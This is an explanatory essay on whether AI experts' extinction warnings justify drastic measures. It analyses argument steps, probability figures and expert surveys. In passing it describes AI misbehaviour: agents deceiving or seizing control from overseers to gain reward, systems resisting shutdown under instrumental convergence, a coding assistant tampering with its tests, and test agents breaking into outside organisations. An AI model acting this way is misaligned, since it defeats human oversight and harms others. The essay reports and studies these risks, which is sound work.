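# Do AI experts' warnings of imminent danger justify urgent, drastic action? The public debate and how to judge it

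## The argument from expert warnings to drastic action

In the dispute about AI and human survival, people often treat two questions as one: whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and what anyone should do about it. Many of those who warn of the danger know the technology firsthand, including the heads of some of the companies that sell AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) for work on the neural networks behind today's systems, have also given warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, thinks the fear is overblown. A person can believe the warning without supporting any of the proposed remedies, which range from stricter testing, through a pause (a temporary halt to training or deploying the most capable systems), to an outright ban.

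### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The risk of a permanent global dictatorship would count, even if nobody died. Most writers picture the catastrophe as a sudden, decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a slower route, in which smaller harms such as misinformation, security holes and economic upheaval weaken institutions for years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

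Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. It can be trivial. For example, a coding assistant meant to write working software may instead learn to tamper with the tests that check its code. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

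Most of the short deadlines rest on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. The term is broader than "intelligence explosion", though people often treat the two as synonyms. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it also covers cases where the loop only speeds progress up by some multiple, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. In August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), AI models already helped to build their successors, but humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The subject is no longer a fringe one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic among its co-authors.

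No one knows how fast the loop might run, but some estimates are startlingly fast. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that AI systems could take over all AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks that within six months of that point, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. He calls the existing evidence for such a strong feedback loop very uncertain.

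Researchers who expect a highly capable system to escape control often reason from two theses set out by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence and its goals vary independently, so greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and remove obstacles, because all of these help it achieve the goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence with the task of making as many paper clips as possible. It would have reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from how companies train AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Developers reward an agent for success, which pushes it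 to collect as much reward as it can. Deceiving the people who give the reward, or taking control away from them, may then earn more reward than doing the job. If the system is far more capable than its overseers, they may not notice in time or may be unable to stop it.

Nobody has yet observed a loss of control on that scale. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, on which more than 100 independent experts advised. They saw early signs of some of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but at levels too low to enable a loss of control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

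### A short chronology

- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing predicts that machines will at some stage take control.
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warns against giving machines purposes that differ from what people want.
- 1965: The mathematician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.
- January 2015: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts sign an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI.
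- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic sign.
- October 2025: Hundreds of public figures call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
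- September 2026: After a summer in which companies disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in protest. Days later its head, Dario Amodei, asks the industry to slow down.
- October 2026: About 400 scientists ask for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyber attacks.
- November 2026: Christiano tells an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

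### The argument in five steps

Good and other early writers voiced the fear and demanded nothing. The signatories of 2015 asked for research, those of March 2023 for a pause, those of 2025 for a ban. The more a warning is supposed to justify, the more has to be true besides the warning itself. Written out in full, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Qualified people report a substantial chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.
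2. The catastrophe may come soon, and the chance to prevent it is closing.
3. Ordinary politics is too slow to act in the time that remains.
4. Measure M would reduce the danger by enough to be worth its costs.
5. So those with the power to take M should take it now.

Nobody can assess step 4 until M is replaced with a specific proposal. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the scientists who wrote in October 2026 want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first, and want a registry of significant security incidents. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. The 2025 signatories want nobody to build superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and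 strong public support for it. An argument for any of these proposals could cite the same experts and the same deadline. But if "drastic" means very costly, coercive, hard to reverse or outside ordinary procedure, the ban is plainly drastic and the registry hardly is, so a good case for the registry does not support the ban.

A reader can also accept some of the steps and reject others. Read literally, step 1 is a fact about what people report, and few dispute it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, says the median answer in one survey of AI researchers was something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. A critic can dispute whether such reports are good evidence, yet might agree that a danger of this kind, if it existed, would arrive fast, that parliaments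 would be late and that M would help. Someone who accepts the 10% but spreads it over a century denies step 2. Someone who thinks the danger is both real and near can still deny step 3 by arguing that existing agencies already have the powers they need. Even if the first three steps hold, step 4 fails if developers in other countries would carry on, or if M would do more harm than it prevented.

Step 5 does not follow from the other four, for two reasons. First, Step 4 in effect compares M with doing nothing, so a milder measure might do nearly as well while imposing much smaller burdens. Second, a measure's benefits can outweigh its burdens without anyone having the right to impose it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this second point in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government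 that acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, above all when the policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Applied strictly, that principle would probably forbid a fair amount of ordinary safety regulation, since reasonable people disagree about many risks. The requirement to explain the probability is more modest and harder to reject.

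### Who rejects which step

Christiano accepts the whole argument, at least for a slowdown. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces his Toronto lectures. In Rob Wiblin's summary, developers should probably slow down now, until the security, governance and risk management needed for a sharper slowdown later are in place. This is firmer than Christiano's position in September, when he listed "slowing development as necessary" as one of several things developers could do. Bengio also considers it necessary to slow the most advanced systems so that society can prepare its protections, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which relays WIRED interviews.

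Other people accept the danger but reject the proposed measure. The philosopher Toby Ord regards existential risk from AI as a reason for "proceeding with due caution", not for abandoning the technology. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence might help reduce other existential risks, such as those from engineered organisms, in which case a ban would forgo that protection as well as cost money. Even Christiano concedes part of this, mentioning in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) the risks of not using powerful AI systems while rival companies and nations do. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, objects at step 3 instead. She told Reuters in October 2026 that the AI Act, the Union's existing AI law, is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

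Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes the reaction of Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, to Coxon's resignation. He disagrees "around timing" and thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he finds the account of the two companies' thinking disconcerting and plausible. The disagreement about timing matters because much of the later argument depends on the urgency claim in step 2, which says that the chance to prevent a harm will soon be gone, so waiting for more evidence is itself dangerous. Without that deadline, the ordinary political process may be fast enough, and legislators can wait to see whether the danger grows before they choose a drastic M. Marcus can therefore share much of the alarm about how the companies behave without having to support an emergency measure.

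LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker reject the warning itself. LeCun attributes the security incidents of 2026 mainly to engineering failures, and he has argued that a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programmed one in. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that it would need no separate drive, because a machine can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence, in a passage quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* by Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk seriously. Pinker says that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary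 sense of the word, and that his argument needs only for this trend to continue past the human level. That seems a fair answer to Pinker's objection to the concept of intelligence. Pinker's separate point about experiment affects how quickly a very intelligent system could use its intelligence to gain power, and if that would be slow, step 2 is weaker too.

Narayanan and Kapoor are close to this group, but their objection is that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, which leaves open how large the risk is. They also deny step 4, and would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to absorb harms and recover from them. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review of their work, they think drastic interventions will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures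 Project, disputes several of the premises behind this view: that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that people can keep a system under control without first aligning its goals with theirs. These are mostly disagreements about fact, and a few years' evidence could narrow at least the first two, but anyone who accepts step 2 will worry that a few years is too long to wait.

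The last group prioritizes present harms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told WIRED that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. She gives the example of AI in nuclear operations, where an unreliable model could cause a catastrophic failure. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the technology critic Paris Marx goes further, regarding the apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the companies' products and plays down their more ordinary harms.

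Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer some academic support for this position. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their review is a limited guide to the current debate because they searched for papers in September 2024, well before the incidents of 2026, and excluded blogs, books and commentaries, where they acknowledge much of the argument takes place.

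Someone who puts present harms first can accept the first three steps and object only to step 4, on the grounds that attention, money and laws devoted to a speculative danger are not available for a real one. The strength of this objection depends on whether the two kinds of danger are separate. Hinton has said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on the harms of existing systems, are not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate the two kinds of danger, because the harms that worry Gebru are the early stages of the slow route to catastrophe. If that is right, some measures against present harms would also reduce existential risk, and the trade-off would be greatest for measures that address only a sudden takeover, such as a ban on superintelligence.

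## What a warning actually says

The expert warnings behind calls for drastic action are not all about the same outcome. To compare two warnings, a reader needs to know the outcome, probability and date each one gives, and the condition under which the speaker expects that outcome, such as "if built with present methods" or "if nothing is done". Many warnings leave out at least one of these, and readers tend to fill the gap with something they heard elsewhere.

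In September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton on the BBC programme *Newsnight* whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible figure. The outcome he warned of is extinction, and the probability is about 10%. The decade comes from Derbyshire's question, and Hinton didn't dispute it. He stated no condition. NDTV opens by saying he endorsed "more than" 10%, but that also comes from the question, not his answer.

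### Outcome, probability, date and condition

Amodei's warning of the same month concerns a disaster short of extinction. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei's essay, which Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes at length, imagines a more capable swarm that is about as misaligned. His "worry" is that within 6–12 months such a swarm "could be capable" of seizing the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no probability that a swarm will do this. He separately puts the chance of "civilizational catastrophe" at 10–25%, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

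Even one speaker's figure can refer to different outcomes in different reports. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of "catastrophic harm", while Common Dreams gives it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity. An event that killed a hundred million people would count as the first but not the second.

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It gives no probability, so someone could sign it whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 90%.

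Coxon used only the word "could" in his resignation posts. In the best-known sentence, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he described what other people think, writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Veiga credits Coxon with an estimate of 10% within the next decade. That figure may come from another of his posts, but it is close to an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and replied to Coxon in public. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger as writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

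Hubinger also wrote that Coxon was correct, although they gave different periods. From September 2026, the end of the decade is three or four years away, while "the next decade" runs until 2036. Other warnings give a date for something other than the catastrophe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, which gives a period for the decisions rather than the deaths.

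In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that how humanity acts over the next year "will have great consequence" for the future, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He called for the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" but did not say which. The statistician Will Fithian complained, in a post that Common Dreams quotes, that Wang gave no hint that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

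Some warnings give a clear date without making clear what will happen by then. Hinton told *Newsnight* that he used to think "it" was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. The headline of Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) links this to the risk of extinction, but "it" could at least as easily refer to the arrival of machines smarter than people.

The condition matters most for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are close to certain of the outcome, but only if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. International Business Times mistakenly treats their near-certainty and Hinton's 10% as estimates of the same thing. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that anybody builds such a system within ten years, and a 95% chance of extinction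 if they do. The combined probability is 9.5%, close to Hinton's figure. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether the two sides disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is or about how soon it will arrive.

| Warning | Outcome | Probability | Date | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Extinction | None | None | None | International Business Times |
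| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | Near certainty | None | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | International Business Times |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 10% | Within a decade (from the question) | None | NDTV |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within the next decade | None | CBS News |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents able to take over the internet | None ("my worry", "could") | 6–12 months | AI keeps advancing at an accelerating rate | Tom's Guide |
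| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | None ("could") | End of the decade | None | LBC |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | About 50% | None for the deaths; 2–10 years for the decisive actions | None | Irving |
| Wang, November 2026 | Humanity loses control | None ("hard to imagine" keeping it) | None for the loss; one year for the actions that matter | Unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or AI 1,000 times more capable than people | TheWrap |

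### Converting a probability over time

Readers can compare figures for different periods by converting them to a yearly rate, most simply by assuming that the risk is the same every year. If the probability over n years is P, the chance of getting through all n years is 1 − P. The yearly risk r therefore satisfies (1 − r)^n = 1 − P, which gives r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For 10% over ten years, r is about 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. The gap grows with the probability. For 50% over ten years, the yearly risk is about 6.7%, while division gives 5%. Over a century, 10% is only about 0.1% a year.

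A yearly risk of 1.05% adds up to 10% over ten years, but only about 4.1% over the first four. Changing Hubinger's "next decade" to Coxon's "end of the decade" while keeping the 10% therefore more than doubles the yearly risk.

The constant rate simplifies the arithmetic, but the people giving the warnings probably don't think the risk is constant. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up that present chatbots pose a low risk of extinction and that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. On that view, most of the danger comes in the later years of the ten-year period. If the risk were zero for five years and constant for the next five, a total of 10% would mean about 2.1% a year in the second half. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says there is a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030. He and Hinton clearly disagree, but if the risk followed this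 pattern, their numbers could both be right, because Huang's covers only the years to 2030 and Hinton's covers the years to 2036.

Irving's 50% can't be converted to a yearly rate in this way because it has no date. It would mean 29% a year if the deaths came within two years, 6.7% if they came within ten, and 1.4% if they came within fifty, which is not far above Hinton's rate. So it would be wrong to say that Irving considers next year five times as dangerous as Hinton does.

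### From a warning to a headline

The popular version of these warnings is that AI will kill us by 2030. Within weeks, Coxon's sentence was being reported in nearly that form. He had written that many of the people building AI privately expect the worst. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) links to a story headlined "Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says 'AI Could Kill Us All By End Of Decade'", which presents the belief as Coxon's own. He may well share it, since he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", so the headline doesn't grossly distort his view. But it turns a claim about many insiders into the opinion of one 27-year-old. "The end of the decade" then became a specific year, 2030, which is the date in Huang's denial.

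The only qualifier left in Amodei's warning was "could", and one version of the Tom's Guide headline dropped it, changing "we could be" 6–12 months away from a takeover of the internet to "we're". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, gives the correct range in the headline but only the lower end, "within half a year", in the opening paragraph.

A report can also attach a warning's condition to a different part of the warning. Veiga reports that a swarm might take over the internet in six months to a year unless companies spend more time on safeguards. In the passage that Tom's Guide quotes, Amodei instead connects the lack of guardrails to what happens afterwards, when the damage would keep growing. Veiga's version is a reasonable summary of an essay that asks for a slowdown, but it makes the first danger sound more avoidable than the passage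 does.

Nobody in the table made the popular claim that AI will kill us by 2030. The closest match is a conditional prediction from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic. In a BBC interview, he predicted "extinction in the next few years" if governments do not step in, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026).

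The short form also leads people to think of the chatbot on their phone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about the danger, told AFP that the existential fears do not concern current systems. He thinks human misuse, such as an AI-enabled terror attack, is the higher risk in the next year or two, Gulf News reports. Neither Russell nor Hubinger claimed that today's chatbots are an existential danger, so finding one harmless is not a reason to dismiss their warnings.

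### What a p(doom) figure can mean

People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the strictest sense, this probability is a betting rate. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% should be as willing to bet on doom as on drawing the one marked ball out of ten. The winner of a bet on extinction can't collect afterward, but the bet can still work if the pessimist takes the money first. Suppose she receives $100 today and has to repay an agreed amount in ten years if the world still exists. Ignoring interest, she breaks even if that amount is about $111, because she thinks there is only a 90% chance she will have to pay it.

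Few of the published probabilities look like odds someone would bet at. Irving's 50% is closer to a summary of how unsettled the arguments are. In remarks that the Russian-language Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* relays from the British *Express*, he says that some years ago he put the risk at 10–90%, found he could not narrow it, and decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. He does not expect the chance to leave that range before humanity has either survived or not. His account is candid, but it shows that the 50% adds little to the range. Someone who knew almost nothing about a yes-or-no question could arrive at the same number in the same way. Irving does claim to know that the arguments rule out both confident answers, and a sceptic should dispute that claim rather than the midpoint.

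Hinton uses numbers more to express alarm. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He has called his 10–20% a gut feeling, and told CNN that any such estimate is "a wild guess". But he told *Newsnight* that an estimate of 1% would be very foolish, so he does not think all guesses are equally good. He seems to think nobody knows enough to be 99% sure of safety. That is easier to defend than the 10%, though a critic could say the same reasoning would rule out a low estimate of risk for almost any unprecedented technology.

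A 10% estimate can be used directly in a cost-benefit calculation if the speaker would bet at those odds. But if the speaker only meant "take this seriously", the result would be far more precise than anything they claimed.

### The charge that the numbers are unscientific

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific". Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) quotes Huang making the same complaint about Hinton on a podcast in October: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". The criticism is largely fair. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no record of superintelligent systems to count. Events also couldn't easily prove Hinton wrong, because someone with a 10% estimate already expects humanity to be alive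 in 2036.

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal develops the objection. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want people to look at the specific pathways to disaster, and at the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims". Their main example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction. In their account, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to do so. They ask why an AI that could take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. This is a good question, though the answer might be that the nuclear route is more dangerous than RAND thought.

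They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard, and that safety work should concentrate on plausible catastrophes, mostly ones in which people misuse AI. This may be sound advice about priorities, but it does not make the overall danger smaller. Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so a catastrophe is at least as likely as extinction.

Russell doubts that anyone can list the pathways, though he suggests some himself. He says an AI might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack into early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. But he compares people to chimpanzees, who probably couldn't explain how humans might wipe them out. If he is right, the lack of a convincing pathway is weak evidence of safety. Yet anyone could use the same argument to defend any claim about a superintelligence against criticism, however far-fetched. A fair compromise is to ask for pathways when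 a warning concerns systems of the next year or two, as Amodei's does, and to accept that warnings about much more capable systems will be vaguer and deserve less confidence.

The usual reply to the objection is that people still have to decide what to do, even without a number. Irving, for example, writes that they will have to act despite the uncertainty. A government that leaves AI companies alone has also made a choice, which is sensible only if the danger is small enough to live with. Critics of the numbers also rely on some idea of how likely things are to go wrong, just without a percentage. Abbass says that the situation is "still controllable" and wants governments to regulate in an "agile" way. Huang does give a percentage, 0%, which is a bolder claim than Hinton's because he would have to rule out every pathway to defend it.

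Still, an estimate based on a guess is no more reliable because a decision has to be made. Some decisions hardly depend on the number. For example, a cheap registry of security incidents may be worth having whether the risk is 1% or 50%. But if a measure is so costly that it makes sense at 10% and not at 1%, its supporters need a reason to prefer the higher figure, and Hinton's gut feeling is not enough on its own.

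## How much the experts' word is worth

The main reason to prefer an estimate of 10% to a critic's 0.1% is the standing of the people who give it. Most readers can't check the technical case themselves, and researchers on both sides have similar honours. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they present, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

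All five are indirect, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that indirect evidence won't reliably take anyone from doubt to a better justified judgement. But it also accepts that trying to work out the technical question oneself is extremely unpromising, so people who have to vote or legislate may have nothing better to go on.

### Arguments

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but can sometimes see whether one expert has answered another's arguments. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, while her own points go unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that she knows more. He warns that a quick, smooth delivery may only reflect practice at debating.

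Neither side of the AI dispute clearly wins on this test. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* presents both sides on whether an AI could kill everyone with a virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into building and releasing one, and Soares suggests it could use an autonomous laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts it. He says that sequence, temperature and order all matter, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Otherwise, he says, drug design would be easy. Xing's answer is more specific, but it describes how hard the task is with present knowledge, while Larsen assumes a system that plans far better than people do. A novice can't tell how much better planning would help in a laboratory.

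### Agreement between experts

It seems natural to count heads, but Goldman shows when counting adds nothing. Let H be the claim that a danger is real, and suppose that expert X believes H. How far this should move a novice depends on the ratio between two probabilities:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

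P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y agrees equally often whether or not X is right.

A novice who gives H a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. If she hears an alarm that an expert is three times as likely to raise when H is true as when it is false, her odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. The same alarm from a second, fully independent expert of the same quality raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If she instead hears it from a thousand people who only follow the first expert, she should stay at 25%.

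Language models are the clearest example in this debate of a source that repeats other people's views. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about extinction. The researchers warn that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts.

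Human experts are less bound to agree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun became known for closely related work but reached different conclusions, so a shared background does not determine what an expert concludes. Christiano argues from how companies train agents, while Bostrom reasoned from goals in general, so Christiano has some chance of noticing an error that Bostrom missed. Other agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the warnings of September 2026 appeared within days of each other, partly in reply to the same resignation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports one of these warnings, from Christiano.

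Signing a statement also shows agreement only with what it says. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They say there is a "real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, but the statement does not mention extinction.

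### What the surveys measured

Surveys seem to avoid the problem of relying on famous voices. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that questions researchers who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, presents the 2023 round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned a panel of 272 experts; they also mention an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a small poll by the news site Cybernews.

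| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 researchers on this question | Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% | *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*; Portfolio |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
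| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI specialists and practised forecasters | Chance of human extinction from AI this century | Roughly 3% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | 272 experts | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 | Saeri and colleagues |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Whether self-improving AI could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% "very", 33.3% "somewhat" plausible | Playtech |

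The most famous number comes from an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2022. It had 738 participants, but each received only some of the questions. Only 162 people answered the one asking how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median answer was 10%. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that over 700 academics and researchers had taken a survey on AI risk, and that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Retellings turned this into "half of AI researchers", although half of the people who answered the question is only 81 people.

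A sample of 162 people can represent 738 respondents quite well if the questions are assigned at random. The inference from those respondents to the whole field is weaker. The essay also left out the condition about losing control. When AI Impacts asked about "future AI advances" in general, the 2022 median was 5%.

The later rounds have larger samples but the same weakness. For the latest one, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about one in ten. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. About 51% of those who answered a question on extinction or disempowerment gave at least a 10% chance. Among everyone invited, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, depending on how the people who didn't reply would have answered. It is surely far from both extremes, but the replies alone can't show where it lies. Frontier developers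 publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably under-represented.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the framing of the question inflates the fear. Wording affected the answers in 2023, when the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how AI Impacts asked.

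The blogger Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, looks instead at how far apart the answers are. In the latest round, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Respondents plainly don't agree on a single number, but about three quarters of them put the chance at 1% or higher, so most agree that the risk is not negligible. That counts against Huang's 0% if one extends his claim beyond 2030. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay adds that some low estimates probably assume that governments will step in. A government can't use estimates that assume this as a reason to do nothing.

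The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on one-off questionnaires by running a tournament in which participants argued with each other for months. The 3% in the table was the median among the AI specialists. Superforecasters, who have proven records on ordinary political and economic questions, came out at about 0.4%, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap. The institute now runs a standing panel and scores its members' forecasts as events unfold. In spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not", though it considered the odds still worryingly high.

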